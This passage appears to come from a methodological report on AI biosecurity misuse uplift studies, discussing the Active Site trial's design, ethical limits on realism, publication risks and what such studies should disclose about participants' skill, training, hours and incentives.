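Critics of Active Site's trial have proposed making it more realistic by letting both arms use email, messaging and discussion forums, with AI as the only difference. Active Site blocked email and messaging, and let participants read forums but not post. The proposal would give a better estimate of what AI adds to an attacker's other resources. But it would also expose the control arm to AI, because strangers on a forum may paste in a chatbot's answer. A cheaper compromise would be to give both arms a fixed number of hours with a human adviser who does not use AI.

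### Ethical limits on realism

Performance on the harmless task in a misuse study may not predict performance on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking this by measuring how well results on one safe task predict results on similar tasks. They suggest a threshold, for example, of explaining more than 25% of the variation in new data, but their appendix gives a minimum correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6%. Researchers would still have to assume that the relationship extends to dangerous tasks that they cannot test.

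Studies also can't fully reproduce an attacker's persistence, because an attacker may carry on through exhaustion, debt or fear, while participants must be free to leave. Active Site told volunteers that they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had worked. A very large bonus could make people feel unable to stop, and in a laboratory it could encourage them to rush unsafely. It is also hard to justify asking participants to deceive strangers to get advice, as an attacker might.

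A study that teaches novices to use AI expertly and then gives them months of relevant laboratory practice leaves them with skills they could misuse. Screening participants and using harmless tasks reduce this risk but do not remove it. Publishing the most effective prompts and tools could also help attackers who were not in the study.

Active Site had an ethics board review its protocol and a separate advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publication. Paskov and colleagues recommend similar boards and tiered access, in which the public gets a general account and approved reviewers see the sensitive details. Participants' skill, training, hours and pay are rarely sensitive, so security is not a good reason to leave them out.

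### What a report should disclose

McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to report participants' AI training and earlier experience, the models they could use, and any safeguards or added tools. To judge which adversaries a result applies to, readers need somewhat more:

- **Skill:** how the researchers measured AI skill and field knowledge, whether they did so before randomisation, and the uplift at each level
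- **Training:** what the course covered, how long it lasted, which arms took it, and how many people reached the required standard
- **Hours:** the cap, the hours that each arm actually worked, the rules on outside study, and how many people were still working at the end
- **Incentives:** the hourly rate, the size of any bonus, and exactly what a participant had to do to earn it
- **Outside help:** the equipment, materials and advice that the study supplied
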